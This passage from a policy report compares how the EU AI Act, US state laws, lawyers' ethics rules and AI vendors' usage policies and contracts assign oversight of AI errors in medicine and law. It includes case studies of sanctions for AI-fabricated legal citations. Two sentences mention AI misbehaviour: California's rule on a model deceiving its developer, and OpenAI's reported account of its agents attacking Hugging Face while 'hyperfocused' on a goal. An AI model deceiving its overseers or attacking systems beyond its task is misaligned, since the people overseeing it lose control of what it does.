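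Oversight duties will be harder to enforce than to draft. An inspector can easily confirm that a hospital appointed an overseer, but not that the overseer catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes this point about the Act in general, arguing that regulators can set standards and thresholds for documentation or accuracy, but that conventional compliance tests do not easily measure effective oversight.

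Two further duties protect people affected by Annex III systems. Deployers must tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains. Neither duty covers a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act therefore entitles patients to know that an emergency triage program sorted them, but not that they were sent home on the discharge assistant's advice.

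### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

| Rules | Original start | Current position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | Start on December 2, 2027 |
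| High-risk products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Start on August 2, 2028 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 | In force, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Transparency towards people who encounter AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 | In force, with a short extension for marking some AI-generated content |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model share the exemption. A vendor therefore has some reason to launch before August 2028 and then keep the design unchanged, although that is difficult with software built on language models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, so the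 rules may then cover those at many public hospitals.

The amendments also aim to spare makers of medical devices and similar products from meeting the same requirement twice. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection. That range excludes Article 26, so the Commission could trim the vendor's duties under Articles 13 and 14 but not the hospital's duty to follow the vendor's instructions. Hospitals could then get less guidance on oversight if device law requires less of it in the instructions than Article 13 does.

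Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of every AI system. It used to require them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Now they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU would have gone further by moving the duty to national governments and the Commission. A hospital could probably satisfy the new wording with a short course on what its AI assistant tends to omit, even if some doctors learned nothing from it.

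### When a hospital becomes a provider

A hospital can take on a vendor's duties in addition to its own. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A deployer also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Changes that the original provider planned for in its assessment do not count as substantial, so adjusting an ordinary setting should not make the hospital a provider.

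The rule on changes of purpose is especially relevant to chatbots. A hospital might write a system prompt telling a general-purpose chatbot to judge who is fit for discharge, then install it on every ward. If the result is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the hospital becomes its provider and takes on all the duties that the vendor of a purpose-built assistant would have.

The chatbot's developer must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them. But the duties don't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer can easily include such a statement, which would leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties but without the information it needs to perform them.

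The Commission's draft guidelines make it harder for developers to avoid the duties of a high-risk provider. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, reports that a developer is deemed to intend high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful without consistently excluding them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the developer's marketing or examples promote them. The developer may then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

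A single doctor who asks a chatbot about discharge probably does not change its purpose, because the Act ties intended purpose to the provider's own instructions, marketing and technical documents, which the doctor's question does not alter. A department that told all its doctors to use the chatbot this way would come closer to changing its purpose. According to CERRE, the Commission was still developing its guidelines on Article 25 in June 2026, so it is not yet clear exactly when such use would change a chatbot's purpose.

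The same article gives some help to vendors that build on another company's model. It requires the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. If the hospital that runs Qwen on its own premises built a high-risk assistant with it, the text would seem to require a written agreement with Alibaba, though such an agreement seems unlikely for a model that anyone can download.

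### General-purpose models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, but it places these duties only on their makers. Article 53 requires a maker to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and inform companies that build the model into their own systems. Article 55 also requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, test them by deliberately trying to make them fail, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A systemic risk is one that could significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or its harm to society, so a wrong answer about one patient is too small to count as one.

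None of this covers a professional's ordinary use. Article 53 requires makers to give information to a "downstream provider", a company that integrates the model into a system. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot is not a downstream provider. The law is unclear even for some companies that alter a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) considers a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) without legally creating a new one. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that such a change complies.

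Supervision is also split. When one company makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, while national authorities supervise the hospitals that use the chatbot. For medical devices, national authorities supervise both the developer and the hospital. Unlike the FDA or a US medical board, an authority in an EU country could therefore investigate the discharge assistant's vendor and the hospital's use of it together from August 2028, at least if the country gives both tasks to the same body.

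### One doctor, two systems

Suppose an employed doctor in the EU asks the discharge assistant whether a patient can go home, then asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question. The assistant is a high-risk medical device that came on the market after August 2028. The hospital allows staff to use the chatbot but has not adapted it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 has applied since August 2026. The article requires the chatbot's maker to let users know that they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious.

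| Who | Duties for the discharge assistant | Duties for the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Articles 53 and, for the most capable models, 55; a written agreement with the vendor | Articles 53 and, for the most capable models, 55 |
| Maker of the product | Safe design, outside assessment, instructions, oversight measures | Tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Hospital | Follow instructions, appoint and support overseers, check input data it controls, monitor, keep logs, report dangers, support AI literacy | Support AI literacy |
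| Employed doctor | None under the Act | None under the Act |

If the doctor is self-employed, the hospital's duties become the doctor's. With the assistant, the doctor must act as overseer and ensure their own competence to do so. With the chatbot, the doctor must support the AI literacy of staff, though the doctor may have no staff. National negligence law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive separately govern compensation for the patient.

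The hospital has far fewer duties when a doctor uses the chatbot than when a doctor uses the assistant, even though both give advice on the same patient and nobody has tested the chatbot for that purpose. The hospital could sensibly ban the chatbot for discharge decisions. But the Act also gives it some incentive to let doctors use the chatbot and avoid writing down anything that looks like a change of purpose.

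### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a case of sepsis after a bad discharge would not qualify. A hospital that uses a frontier model but does not develop one has no duties under the law.

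Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it regulates large frontier developers and places no duties on hospitals or doctors. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that laws of this kind focus on failure in the model and neglect the people around it. California law counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if it materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but it does not mention anyone else who prompted, configured or deployed the model. Singhal prefers rules that trace an action from provider to deployer to overseer, such as the EU's high-risk rules.

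That criticism is fair of anyone who presents SB 53 as a general AI safety law, but less fair of the law itself, which covers rare disasters and reasonably focuses on the companies that can test for them. It would be a problem if legislators concluded that they had now dealt with AI and didn't need to consider the hospital.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much closer to the European model. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments. But it exempted some health care AI recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them, so a doctor's involvement could again narrow what the law covered.

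The 2024 Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to start. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan legislative committee. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the governor was among those who criticized the original law as too broad.

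The replacement still binds deployers but requires much less of them. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers have lighter duties too. The old law would have required them to keep a public inventory of use cases and disclose known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovery, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

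Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For tools that only advise a professional, much will depend on how courts read "materially". A deployer could argue that the professional made the decision and the tool only contributed to it. That argument would be strongest where the professional actually reviewed the tool's advice. If the professional accepts nearly all of that advice, the deployer's own records may show it.

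Congress has not enacted a general law that divides AI duties between developers and deployers, and the bills of autumn 2026 remain proposals. Such a law could affect hospitals more through the state laws it overrides than through the duties it adds. Goodwin lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the pressures behind Colorado's change of course. A federal law that displaced state AI laws and bound only frontier developers would remove Colorado's remaining duties on deployers without replacing them.

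### Whether to bind developers alone

The best practical argument for laws that bind only developers is that a regulator can watch a few dozen model developers far more easily than the thousands of organisations linked to them in the map by Cen and colleagues. Developers also employ the people who know how to test models, and fixing a model at the source helps everyone who uses it downstream. A further reason comes from Singhal, a critic of these laws, who points out that a systematic flaw in a model reaches all its deployments at once unless something downstream catches it.

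The other argument for placing fewer duties on deployers is the burden of compliance. A two-doctor clinic cannot evaluate a language model, and requiring it to would probably produce paperwork or keep the clinic from using AI at all. Legislators evidently found this argument persuasive in 2026, when the EU and Colorado lightened or postponed duties on deployers after complaints about compliance costs.

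Harm also depends on how people use a system. Singhal borrows from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the principle that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any single component. Constantino gives the example of Robodebt, which the Australian government used from 2016 to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The system miscalculated debts, and recipients had to prove the debts were wrong. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and Constantino faults the government for relying on the output without having anyone verify it. Better design would have prevented many of the errors, but the government also chose to treat the output as a debt, and a duty on the software developer would not have changed that choice.

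The case for binding only developers is therefore strong for flaws in the model itself but weak for flaws that a deployer introduces, such as an incomplete laboratory feed. The burden of compliance is a good reason to give a small clinic lighter duties, but a poor reason to exempt a large hospital with its own IT department. Even a large hospital can do little to oversee a product if the developer need not explain how it fails. The deployer's duties in Article 26 therefore depend on the developer's duties in Article 13, and a legislature that copied only the deployer's duties would mostly be deciding in advance to blame deployers when the product fails.

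## Law: a regulated lawyer using an unregulated model

The rules for legal practice already come close to binding only the user. A lawyer needs a licence, answers to the court for every document filed there, and can lose the right to practise, but nobody has to approve the language model that helped draft the document. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it helps judges research and interpret the law, but not when a lawyer uses the same software to argue before them.

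This is the reverse of medicine. The rules on how lawyers use their tools are old and strict, and judges enforce them.

### The duties that make a lawyer the overseer

US states set their own rules for lawyers, mostly following a model code from the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's main national body. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied that code to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which explains what each existing duty requires of a lawyer who uses a chatbot. The opinion is advisory and created no new duties.

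The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand reasonably well what a tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who uses a chatbot to brainstorm can check less than one who pastes its text into a brief. The duty of supervision requires senior lawyers to set policies and train staff, and a lawyer who delegates work remains responsible for it. The duty of candour forbids lawyers from making false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have made.

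Confidentiality limits what a lawyer may enter into an AI tool. If the tool learns from its users' inputs, the lawyer first needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter does not count. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two under a court's protective order. The department detected the upload, which a judge could not have noticed from reading the lawyer's briefs.

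The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for time spent prompting the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A lawyer on a fixed fee cannot charge extra for the review, so time spent on it reduces the lawyer's profit.

Judges can enforce much of this directly through Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which many state courts have copied. Whoever signs a court filing certifies a belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. *Park v. Kim*, a case note from the Food and Drug Law Institute, reports that a federal appeals court read this as requiring lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on. The rule also binds people who represent themselves. It has applied to filings prepared with chatbots since lawyers began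 using them, although it doesn't mention AI.

Some courts have added explicit rules anyway. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately. This changes very little for a careful lawyer, but it may help with people who don't know about Rule 11.

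### Who had checked the filing

In the leading English ruling, *Ayinde*, the High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In the first, a barrister challenged a London council's failure to house a homeless man and cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The court thought she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and lied about it. The law centre that instructed her had not checked them, and when the council's lawyers asked about the missing cases, it dismissed the problem as cosmetic. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

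The second case was a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank. The solicitor filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research.

The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was junior. It also concluded that written guidance on AI was not enough by itself. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must now take practical steps, and later courts will look at whether they did. This moves part of the duty from the individual to the organisation, much as the AI Act does for a hospital.

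American judges have imposed harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, a lawyer defending a former state prison commissioner used ChatGPT to add supporting citations to two motions. Neither he nor the colleagues who signed with him checked the citations. The judge thought fines had failed to deter lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI.

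In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appointed to represent a criminal defendant on appeal told a staff member to upload court documents to CoCounsel, a specialist AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and have it generate first drafts of the briefs. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* reports that he did not sufficiently review the results. The main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious before they read it, according to passages of the opinion reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* states that the lawyer conceded that three quotations were false and that his briefs misrepresented two precedents. He had practised for 40 years without discipline. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State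 Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, is the most instructive case because the lawyer and his firm knew the risks well. The partner who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa recounts that the partner was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Opposing counsel found errors in the brief within days.

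The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, called the duty of inquiry "nondelegable". She wrote that a lawyer can't fulfill it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program" (Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. This firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training, so the court spared the firm but made the partner pay $2,500 himself.

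That outcome is fair to the firm, but it shows how little a policy can achieve. The firm had done nearly everything Opinion 512 recommends, yet nobody with final responsibility opened the cited cases.

Penalties for similar mistakes vary widely. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with another appellate ruling from the same week and found that the courts agreed on the duty to verify but differed on how harshly to respond to a breach. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In Canada, a lawyer who used fabricated citations must pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the licensing body (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). By contrast,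 the federal district court in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who disclosed his errors quickly and took full responsibility.

Candour after discovery seems to explain only part of the variation, since the lawyer in *Farris* also admitted his errors. Lawyers are also responsible for briefs they sign but did not write. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated authorities had violated Rule 11, although it released one from further sanctions.

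### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected such rulings from around the world since April 2025. His database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). "Hallucination" is the usual word for false material that a model presents as fact.

The number is a count of court decisions, not an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. A fake citation therefore enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the ruling. Nobody knows how many filings contain undetected AI text, and the database does not count filings in which AI caused no trouble. Its coverage is best for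 the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

The number of new cases has been falling, which is more informative than the total. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter stood at 117 with more than a month to go. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, all things considered. The growth of AI use gives this some support. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. If more filings use AI and fewer produce a recorded fabrication, the risk per filing has probably fallen.

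The remaining errors may also be harder to see, or judges may have stopped writing about the obvious ones. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, is less relaxed than Charlotin. He had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and writes that he "was proved wrong" (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list, which includes suspected and disputed cases, reached 100 entries in October, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025.

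In both collections, most of the people caught are not lawyers. UNC Law Library puts the American split at about 60% self-represented people and 40% lawyers. In Lee's list, 64% of entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. A bar authority has no power over most of these people. A judge can still reject their filings or order them to pay costs, but they have no licence to lose and often lack the training to spot a bad citation.

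### Checks that settle the matter and checks that do not

A lawyer can look up a citation in under a minute and settle whether the case exists. A rule that puts the whole burden of checking on the user therefore suits fabricated cases unusually well, and other errors less well.

| Question | How to check | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the cited case exist? | Look it up | Almost nothing |
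| Is the quotation accurate? | Search the text of the ruling | Whether it is out of context |
| Does the case support the point? | Read the ruling | How a judge would read it |
| Is the argument sound? | Research the question afresh | Whether a contrary case exists that nobody found |
| Is the summary complete? | Read all the documents | Very little, but the summary has saved no time |

The corrected brief in *Leiske* illustrates the third row. After opposing counsel pointed out the fabrications, the partner removed the quotation marks but left the false statements of law in place. The brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the companies they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, so software that checks whether citations exist would have passed it. Will read the case and did not find that idea in it. It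 concerns someone who used corporate funds for personal benefit.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) finds that fabricated citations were the most common error in Charlotin's database up to December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. If tools keep getting better at avoiding invented cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of the kind seen in *Perconti*, which take a lawyer perhaps half an hour to find, compared with a minute for an invented case.

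Summaries are even harder to check. Suppose a company wants to buy a competitor, and its lawyer asks a tool which of the competitor's 500 contracts let the other party cancel after a sale. The tool correctly lists 30. Checking those 30 will not reveal any contract the tool missed, as with the missing blood culture in the discharge case.

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who has tested a tool by hand on a smaller set of documents, and found its summaries accurate, need not reread everything. A small test will expose a tool that errs often, but is less likely to reveal the errors of a good one. If the tool misreads one contract in a hundred, a lawyer who tests it on 20 has about an 82% chance of finding no mistakes, and should then expect about five errors among the 500. The lawyer has met the duty as the ABA describes it, but the client may still lose an important contract because of one of those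 errors.

In litigation, opposing counsel has the skill and motive to look for errors, a safeguard that medicine lacks. Opposing counsel twice found the mistakes in *Leiske*. Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check each other's work. According to Currier (2026), quoting the *ABA Journal*, more judges now express frustration with lawyers who fail to point out the other side's fake citations. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a court that ordered the offending lawyers and their firms to pay the other side's fees for identifying fabricated citations.

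But much legal work, such as wills, tax opinions and private advice to settle, has no opponent who reads it. An error there may surface years later or never, and it will not appear in a database of court rulings about false filings. We can therefore infer little about AI errors in the rest of legal practice from the success of the rules against fake citations.

### How often legal tools err

The best-known measurements of hallucination in legal research tools come from a Stanford and Yale team led by Varun Magesh, published in 2025. UNC Law Library cites their finding that leading tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The team put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. These tools search a database of real legal sources before answering, which was supposed to stop them from making things up. The team counted an answer as a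 hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates include many errors subtler than a fake case.

The team ran its tests in 2024, and the products have changed a lot since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison in which three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT each answered roughly 80% of questions accurately, against roughly 70% for lawyers working without AI. The two studies used different questions and different products, so comparing them can't show whether the tools improved. But they suggest that an AI error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison.

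Even a one-in-ten error rate would matter for oversight, because a lawyer cannot tell in advance which answer is wrong. Vendors' marketing has not always helped lawyers judge this risk. Charlotin compared legal-technology companies' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly (beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026)).

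The duty of competence requires a lawyer to understand a tool's limitations, but no rule requires the vendor to measure or publish them. The profession cannot fix this by itself. Article 13 of the AI Act will require the vendor of a high-risk medical assistant to state its tested accuracy. The maker of a legal research tool owes an American lawyer no such statement unless a contract requires it. A large firm can run its own tests, but a lawyer practising alone will mostly rely on the sales material, or on the reputation of a database that lawyers have trusted for decades, as the lawyer in *Farris* may have done.

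In *Farris*, the court sanctioned the lawyer but did not order the vendor to change anything. This is normal, since the vendor was not before the court and had signed nothing. But each sanction corrects only one user, and other lawyers can still get the same kind of error from the same product.

### Suing the developer for practising law

In an Illinois lawsuit, the insurer Nippon Life seeks to apply lawyers' licensing rules to the developer itself, accusing OpenAI of practicing law without a license. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her that she had signed away the right. According to Nippon, she uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT said he was, and she dismissed her lawyers and continued with ChatGPT's help. ABA Journal's *OpenAI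 sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the complaint counts 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements that followed in the original case. She then used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit.

In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence (Nippon Life 2026). Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). The case was still pending in October, when Kalish reviewed the arguments.

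Kalish thinks a human friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves covers nobody else. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims of interference and abetting require. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which designed the tool and can certainly have intentions. It also cites OpenAI's account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on a goal.

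The argument about intent seems less important for the licensing claim, which depends on whether OpenAI was providing legal services. Illinois courts define the practice of law to include nearly all legal advice to clients. But American courts have also let publishers sell legal handbooks and blank forms without a licence, on the theory that general information is not advice to a particular person. ChatGPT looks more like an adviser than a handbook, since it read one woman's letters and drafted her motions. Nippon may have made its task harder by suing under a statute written for unlicensed individuals. It did not use a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit.

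OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT helps the many people who cannot afford a lawyer use the courts. A ruling that tailored legal help from a chatbot is a crime or a contempt would hurt those people as well as the Dela Torres. OpenAI's position is a little awkward because, as the complaint notes, the company changed its usage policy in October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice without a lawyer's involvement.

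Legislators have taken up the same idea. When Nippon sued, New York's legislature was advancing a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. It is unclear whether the bill would have helped Nippon, which was never a user. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence, but it does not cover lawyers.

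Rules of this kind govern who may give advice, not whether the advice is good, so a chatbot that disclaims any licence before misstating the law could satisfy a ban on posing as a lawyer. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, argues that a professional's own licence is enough while that person supervises the AI, but that a system should need its own licence before it advises people unsupervised. That would bring the law on legal chatbots closer to the FDA's treatment of UpDoc's diabetes software, which also speaks to people directly.

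None of these approaches would have changed much in *Farris* or *Leiske*. When a licensed lawyer uses the tool and signs the result, the person practising law has a licence, so there is little basis for a claim of unlicensed practice. A lawyer who wants the developer to share the cost of an error has to rely on the contract with the vendor.

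## Companies deploying language models: usage rules, contracts and insurance

The vendor usually writes that contract. It matters even more to ordinary companies whose staff use a language model to screen job applicants or answer customers, because most have no licensing body and, outside the EU, few statutes cover how they must oversee a model. Their duties come mainly from two documents the developer publishes, a usage policy that restricts what customers may do with the model and a commercial agreement that settles which party pays when something goes wrong. Hospitals and law firms accept similar documents on top of the rules that already bind their staff.

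### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of a reviewer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, among them medicine, law, credit, hiring and access to health care. In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's output, and have the authority to change it, before a customer passes its advice on to someone or acts on its recommendation about them. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

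Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited these rules to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The broader current version, in effect since November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, covers anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation. It still exempts general information, and internal research or summaries that are not themselves the recommendation. A customer can also skip the review for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

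If the discharge assistant ran on an Anthropic model, its advice to send the patient home would probably count as a high-risk recommendation under Anthropic's usage rules. The doctor would have to review it, and the hospital would have to tell the patient that AI was used, which the EU's AI Act does not require in this case. But the patient has no contract with Anthropic and probably could not enforce either rule. The hospital might argue that the assistant only summarises the chart for internal use, and that the recommendation is the doctor's own.

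OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, insurance and medicine without human review. OpenAI does not define appropriate involvement or specify who must carry out the human review. A doctor who approved the design of a medical app might count as involved without reading any of its answers.

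OpenAI has changed the wording of its rule on tailored advice over the years. In *API usage policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted an older version that prohibited such advice "without review by a qualified professional". The developer had built a chat app that plays an expert doctor on longevity, and wondered whether a professional had to review the messages. The version quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* replaced "review" with "appropriate involvement". It requires the professional to be licensed but is vaguer about what they must do. The newest version applies only to those who build or offer tools for others, so someone like Graciela Dela Torre, who asked ChatGPT about her own legal dispute, no longer seems to break the rule.

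Neither policy requires customers to prove that a review took place. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI's approval after submitting an application, and until that November they had to register their applications. OpenAI now relies on automated and manual monitoring. Anthropic also monitors use and can suspend customers, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* oblige them to answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the model. Monitoring can catch a customer who asks for malware, but it is much worse at showing whether a doctor spent five minutes or five seconds on an answer, because the doctor reads the answer after it has left the developer's servers.

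The human-review rules also have a legal use for the developer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its output and exercise independent judgment, "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. These terms closely follow the first and fourth criteria of the US exemption for decision support, probably by design. They help to show that OpenAI intends professionals to review the output, but they don't show that professionals actually review it. Under the same terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which is hard to reconcile with selling hospitals a product for use in decisions about patients.

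### The enterprise contract, clause by clause

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises correct answers. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of error. Its customers must decide where human review is appropriate and warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 promised that the service would broadly match its documentation, but made the customer solely responsible for judging whether an output was accurate. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services and found that none gave any assurance of quality.

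These disclaimers are defensible. A developer whose model answers questions on any subject cannot know which answers matter, and warranting that all of them are true would come close to insuring everything its customers do. But a vendor could promise a measured error rate on a narrow task, such as finding renewal dates in contracts. Mack suggests in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that warranties be tied to performance measures, with remedies such as retraining the model or crediting the customer's account.

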